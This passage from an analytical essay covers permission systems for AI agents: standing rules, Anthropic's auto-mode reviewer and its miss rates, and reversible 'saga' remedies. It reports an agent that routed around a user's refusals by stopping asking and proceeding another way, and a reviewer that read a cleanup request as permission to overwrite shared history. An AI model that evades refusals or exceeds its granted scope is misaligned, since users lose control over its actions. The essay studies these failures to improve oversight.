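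The researchers also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A developer who clicks "allow" forty times before a deadline may only want to finish work. A system that learns from those clicks, like the permission predictor that Wu and colleagues built, could keep approving similar requests that she allowed only because she was tired.

### Standing rules that postpone the decision

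Rules set in advance should reduce the number of prompts and let people decide before they get tired. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

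One group of 34 people decided on every action. For a second group of 44, a model had already allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant. The remaining 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
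|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

Participants completed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions when they approved each one and 96.9 percent with automated review. Completion was also high with standing rules, but these blocked the fewest actions beyond the task. After adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with approval of each action and 14.5 points lower than with automated review, though the second difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

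The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40 percent compared with approving every action. The time saved was small enough to be due to chance, partly because people spent time setting the rules. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, since people would set the rules only once.

The main weakness was that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Participants had to decide on 199 of the 245 actions that went beyond the task, and they approved 133. "Allow" rules let another 15 through, and "never" rules blocked 31. In the private-information category, "never" would have blocked every unneeded action without affecting any necessary one, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". This was understandable, since they did not know what would come up that day.

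When the agent asked, people with standing rules approved 66.8 percent of the actions beyond the task, compared with 40.3 percent for people who decided on everything and 46.1 percent for people with automated review. Some of this difference is expected, because anyone strongly opposed to a category could choose "never" and then see no prompts about it. But that can't explain why the rules blocked less overall, since the 39.6 percent includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan could not identify the cause. People may trust a request more when they believe their own rules have already filtered it, but the study did not test this.

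Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison. Among the people originally assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approval of each action was 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules.

The study counts an approved action as a failure of protection if it went beyond the task. But someone who reads "buy a $25 lounge pass" and clicks "allow" has consented to the purchase. The results therefore measure how well each method keeps an agent to its original task, not how often the agent acts without permission. Among people who decided on every action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and few would regret that. The approvals for reading bank transactions and private messages are more troubling, although people may have allowed more access to imaginary accounts than they would to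 their own.

A standing rule also depends on software that recognises which actions it covers. Yan used fixed categories in the study with participants but separately tested a model on 120 real tools. Under a simulated "never" rule, the model failed to block 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4 percent of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools to 11 percent but raised the share of other tools interrupted to 7 percent.

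More specific rules might reduce how often the system has to ask. Yan suggests that when a user repeatedly approves messages to one colleague, the system could offer her a rule for that colleague alone. ConLeash's bounded permissions work similarly. The user still has to confirm the rule, so her earlier approvals do not become lasting permission by themselves. But she could confirm it out of habit, so the system should offer such rules rarely and state plainly what they allow.

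### A reviewer that decides when to ask

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that lets Claude read files and edit those inside the project without review, because developers can see and undo such edits. A model quickly classifies each riskier action as allowed or blocked, and examines it more carefully only if the first result is to block it. The quick check alone wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the second check reduced that to 0.4 percent.

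The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, which is a risk in Haryanto's design because the judge reads the planner's reasons. The reviewer also doesn't see the web pages or files the agent has read, so text planted in them can't influence it directly.

Anthropic examined the excessive actions that its reviewer model had let through. In most cases, the model had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. In one example, a user asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission for a command that overwrites the project's shared history. The user wanted the cleanup, but she had not authorised that command, even if Claude thought it would help.

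It missed 11 percent of the clearly dangerous commands planted in the experiment with testers, but up to 81 percent of difficult cases in an outside test. A low miss rate for obvious dangers is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles cases where the scope of the user's permission is unclear.

What happens after the reviewer objects matters as much as how often it does. In Yan's study, the model could only allow an action or ask, and it sent all seven actions beyond the task to the participant. Its detection was perfect, but people approved almost half. If a reviewer detects a share d of such actions and people refuse a share r of those they see, the system stops

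d × r

of them. With Anthropic's 89 percent detection and the 53.9 percent refusal rate in Yan's study, that comes to 48 percent. The two figures come from very different actions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much of a good reviewer's benefit can disappear when people make the final decision.

When Claude Code's reviewer blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way. It involves the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, or when the agent decides to ask. This interrupts the user less, and after a mistaken refusal the agent usually only has to try again. The reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants such an action anyway has to leave automated mode or run the command herself.

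When an inattentive click could do serious harm, that extra step protects people better than another "allow" button. It would be excessive for a $12 travel insurance policy. If Ruth sees the price and wants the insurance, there is no special reason to let her original request override her later choice.

### What makes an approval real

Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person "in the loop" provides oversight only if they have the power to intervene, enough information, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. Approval similarly requires more than a click, so Ruth should see exactly what the action will do, be able to refuse it, and give proof of her answer that the agent can't produce itself.

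A permission prompt should tell the user what the action will do, as in "Pay Hotel Aurora €230 from your Visa card, no refund" rather than "Allow create_booking?" One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* approved an action expecting one result, but the agent did something else. The paper recommends that prompts also say whether the user can undo the action and how. Without that information, two requests to delete a file look the same even if only one file has a backup.

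A refusal has to apply to more than the one tool call it blocks. The same practitioner once refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected those limits. Finding an alternative is often useful. If Ruth refuses to let her assistant pay for a room with her personal card, she may be glad if it finds a free room at a friend's flat, but less so if it charges the original room to her employer's account.

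*Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends letting users distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out a whole approach. A prompt might offer "not with this card" and "don't book this hotel" as separate answers. The gate should record the second as a ban on the booking, whichever tool or account the agent tries next. If Ruth only clicks "no", it is safer to treat both the card and the booking as forbidden until she explains.

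Proof that the agent can't produce itself, such as the biometric check that Vuppala wants for riskier requests, shows that a person answered but not that she read the question. The 910 testers who approved the planted commands were real people, so better identification would not have made any of those commands safer. That is a reason to ask less often and make each question easier to judge, in addition to verifying that a person answered.

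### When a correct refusal loses the deposit

Refusing can be expensive. In a hypothetical example from Bhatia and Neuman, a user asks her assistant to secure a rental apartment. It may pay a holding deposit up to a set limit, and it may send only the documents the application requires. She loses the deposit if the application is not completed. The assistant pays the deposit, which takes the apartment off the market, and then deals with the letting agency's agent.

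That agent requires her complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this goes beyond what she permitted and stops the whole process. Her data is safe, but she loses the deposit and the apartment and receives only an error message.

The monitor was right to withhold the documents, since nobody had allowed the assistant to send them. But a person applying for the apartment could have questioned the demand, asked for a manager or decided that keeping the deposit was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman object that the monitor made this choice for her. They want the system to explain the trade-off and let her choose between losing the deposit and losing privacy before it ends the application.

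Their argument does not require weakening the check. A gate can refuse to send the documents while leaving the application open. Suppose the deposit is €300 and the agency allows two days to complete the application. The assistant could send the documents that the user has approved, ask the agency to justify the rest and show her something like this:

- You have paid a €300 deposit.
- The agency is asking for a full bank history and biometric identification. I have sent neither.
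- If you do not complete the application by Thursday at 5 pm, you will lose the deposit.
- You can negotiate, send the extra documents or withdraw.

This is close to the summary that Bhatia and Neuman propose, which would list what the system has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what it can't reverse. A security log helps an investigator months later but not a user who has to decide by Thursday. Bhatia and Neuman also admit that the user may be asleep or offline. If she doesn't answer in time, the assistant still has no permission to send her biometric data, so it has to forfeit the deposit.

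Asking her at this stage also puts her under pressure. The agency has raised its demands after she paid, and although she can still refuse, the threat of losing €300 may push her into accepting terms she would have rejected at the start. It would be better to ask her before she pays the deposit, when refusing costs her nothing. The assistant could get a list of the required documents from the agency and make payment conditional on that list. If the agency won't commit to one, the assistant should warn her when it asks about the deposit that she could lose the money in a later disagreement.

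### Building the remedy into the permission

For losses that a system can reverse, Bhatia and Neuman adapt an older database technique called *sagas*. A saga divides a long process into steps and pairs each with a *compensating action*, which the system carries out if a later step fails. For example, the system might release a hotel hold if the flight booking fails.

Existing agent designs keep these remedies in the workflow plan. But the plan stays with the agent that made it, so another company's agent receives a permission to act without instructions for undoing the result. Bhatia and Neuman therefore want the system to write the compensating action into the permission token when it creates the token. Ruth's token for a hotel might say:

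- **Permitted action:** hold one room for two nights at up to €200.
- **If the trip falls through:** release that hold and return any refundable payment to the same card.

If the flight fails, the hotel's agent already has instructions and permission to release the room. Setting the remedy in advance also means that a model doesn't have to invent one after an error. Bhatia and Neuman cite research that found it unsafe to restore an agent to an earlier state and simply run it again, because the model may generate a slightly different request than before.

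This could also let the agent keep its permission to clean up when Ruth presses "stop". She would authorise the repair at the start, so she could later withdraw the agent's permission to book without withdrawing its permission to release the hold.

However, the remedy also needs permission, with limits as exact as those on the original action. "Undo everything connected with Lisbon" could cancel a hotel that Ruth had booked herself. Permission for even a narrow remedy may go out of date. If releasing the room was free when she agreed but now costs €80, the agent should ask her again. So the token should specify the booking, the conditions that trigger the remedy and the most it may cost.

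Bhatia and Neuman have not built the system. They note that none of the leading formats for such tokens records what to do if someone withdraws permission after the agent has acted. Recipients can check many tokens without contacting the issuer, which is convenient but makes it harder to tell every company involved that the trip is cancelled. It is also unclear who is legally responsible for the remedy if the letting agency's agent causes the failure but the user's assistant created the token.

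In the apartment example, the remedy would not recover the deposit, which is non-refundable. A token could at most release other reservations and make sure the user gets the facts before she loses the money.

### Whether easy recovery weakens the first check

Bhatia and Neuman worry that developers will let agents guess more often when mistakes are easy to undo, and this worry applies to their own remedy too. They compare this behavior to what economists call *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Safety engineers have long debated a related effect, in which drivers with seatbelts or better brakes take more chances.

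Nobody has measured whether people using agents relax when mistakes seem recoverable, but there are signs that they do. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82 percent of the practitioners surveyed were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees paid less attention to prompts there. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't check edits inside a project, partly because developers can review them in the project's version history.

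It is sensible to check a reversible edit less closely than a bank transfer, and the person who does so usually bears the consequences of a mistake. The danger is greater when the consequences fall on others or the system can reverse only part of the harm. Releasing a hotel room does not compensate the hotel for turning away another guest, and an agency that has read a document still knows what it says after the application is cancelled.

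Bhatia and Neuman's proposal to count every reversal against the agent that caused it would discourage careless guesses, but it could also discourage developers from starting reversals that users need. The record would also have to show why each reversal happened. Canceling Ruth's hotel room is evidence of a mistake if the agent booked the wrong city, even if the hotel gives a full refund, but not if she changed her mind about Lisbon.
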